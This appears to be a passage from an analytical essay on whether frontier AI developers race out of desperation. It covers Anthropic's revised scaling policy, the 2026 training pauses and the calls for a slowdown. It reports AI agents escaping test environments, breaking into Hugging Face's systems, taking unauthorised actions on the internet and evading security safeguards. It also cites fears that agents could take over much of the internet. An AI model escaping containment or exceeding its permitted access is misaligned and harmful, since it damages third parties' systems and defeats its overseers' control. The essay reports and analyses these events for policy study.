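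In the same essay, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He said developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he denied that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If he means this, he doesn't see his position as desperate.

Some people outside the large companies have been much more pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in California, thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In 2022 he argued that survival would require a pivotal act, and he used the destruction of the world's AI chips to illustrate how drastic it would have to be. He expected ruin otherwise and thought such an act would improve humanity's chances,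 which makes it the equivalent of the dying patient's operation. The institute had no AI capable of a pivotal act, and it later campaigned for an international halt to development instead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026 the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The new commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

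| Situation | What Anthropic committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
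| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close, and a competitor can't make a strong safety argument | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. Anthropic promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company itself therefore decides when the promise lapses, and in a close race the promise may never apply.

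Anthropic's explanation was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. The company said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying he did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

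This fits the prediction that a developer who races only because of its rivals will offer to stop if they do. Whether Anthropic would be gambling by continuing depends on what would happen if it paused alone. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if every company pauses and 15 per cent if none does. Continuing is safer if the chance is 17 per cent when Anthropic alone pauses, but if it is 13 per cent, continuing adds 2 percentage points of risk. We would then need another explanation for continuing, such as commercial ambition or a mistaken estimate of the risk. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

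The commercial explanation is easy to support. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A company that cared only about sales would also have wanted to drop a promise that could stop it from releasing products.

People disagree about how much of a promise it had been. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the change pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But the writer also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had described the policy as binding. If the company had relied on the old rule to restrain itself under pressure, it removed the restraint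 just as the pressure grew, much as regulators once relaxed the rules for failing thrifts.

The revision did not make Anthropic's existing models less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis by GovAI, found that the company had not lowered any of its current protections. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it did so before the end of the year.

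### The pauses of 2026

During the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt. Tan expects that serious but survivable accidents like this one will not slow the race.

Both leading companies slowed their AI training. OpenAI paused first, in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and Anthropic followed about two weeks later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Lotz (2026) covers the later pauses in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

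| Month | Company | What it paused | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | some frontier training | an unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| By early September | Anthropic | some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | agents in tests had taken unauthorised action on the internet |
| September | OpenAI | training and evaluation of its most capable models | a model had got round security safeguards and reached the internet |
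| November | Anthropic | the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, until at least January | it wanted better security and alignment, and there had been no incident |

The November delay is the hardest to reconcile with desperation, because no accident forced it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He would be unlikely to give up that much time voluntarily if he regarded second place as ruin. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller experiments continued, which recovered some of the lost time.

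These pauses count against Tan's prediction, but they only weakly support Fudenberg and Koh's model. Stopping is permanent in that model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic lost weeks and could resume when they chose. Both companies had had incidents of their own, so we cannot tell whether Anthropic paused in September because OpenAI had done so, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would suggest.

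A purely commercial company might have done the same. An AI system that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. Like a bank with a high charter value, Anthropic had a lot to lose, because it had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before Amodei announced the November delay.

### Asking everyone to slow down

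Amodei had called for a wider slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
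2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed to match it and that Musk replied, "Dario is right."

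The models predict that a developer who races only because its rivals do would support inspections of this kind. Amodei also thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who believes that more time would help, and sees some chance of getting it, has an alternative to a desperate gamble.

The proposals became more detailed on 30 November. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares Amodei's second essay with one by Altman and Brockman. Amodei wanted a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block dangerous models. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic adopted a trial waiting period of only 14 days for itself. The difference is roughly what one would expect from a company willing to accept much more restraint if its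 competitors must too.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes their statement that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. This ranks never building it above building it recklessly, the opposite of a gambler's preference, but such a statement is easy to make. As Diario TI notes, the essay did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model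 may keep racing for the same reason.

Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted that the company would recognise when that point had come. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would help to distinguish between developers' possible motives, because a developer who would refuse even that pause wants something from AI besides protection from its rivals.

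The AI researcher David Krueger came closest to describing the companies as desperate. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, he argued that their leaders are a few years from building something that frightens them. He thought they want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that is possible. He considered them mistaken, because governments could restrict the chips and energy the race depends on. Krueger was inferring other people's beliefs, and he also named other motives, including money and, for some, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

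The plainest statement that second place would be ruin came from Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary. In September he argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown. An official who believed Bessent's claim would accept almost any risk to stay ahead, but Bessent was defending a policy in public and may have exaggerated. Either way, a government that refuses to slow down gives developers a reason to doubt that anyone will stop the race.

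### Why commercial motives are hard to rule out

Most of this record comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies leading the race. Models of gambling for resurrection predict the most reckless behaviour from a capable developer that has fallen behind and hates to lose. The leaders' caution is therefore only weak evidence of what a trailing developer would do, or what either company would do if it lost its lead.

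Much of what the two companies have done would also make commercial sense if neither thought catastrophe at all likely. A profitable company would enter a promising market before its rivals, drop a promise that only it had made, pause after an embarrassing security failure and ask for rules that also bind its competitors. Warnings of extinction can also advertise a product's power. Many people suspected Hubinger's post of doing so, as it appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The suspicion is less convincing for Coxon, since he had just left the company and was criticising it.

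Companies may also privately resist the restraint they publicly ask for. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its support for evaluators is, although a company might sincerely want national rules and still oppose a particular state law.

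A survey could test the theory more directly, but asking for p(doom) alone would not be enough. The survey would also need to ask each developer how likely catastrophe is if their company continues, if it stops alone and if everyone stops. It would need to ask how bad a rival's victory would be and what risk they would accept to prevent it. Developers who would continue even though they thought stopping alone was safer for everyone might be gambling for resurrection, but those who would continue because they thought stopping alone was more dangerous would not be, however high their p(doom).
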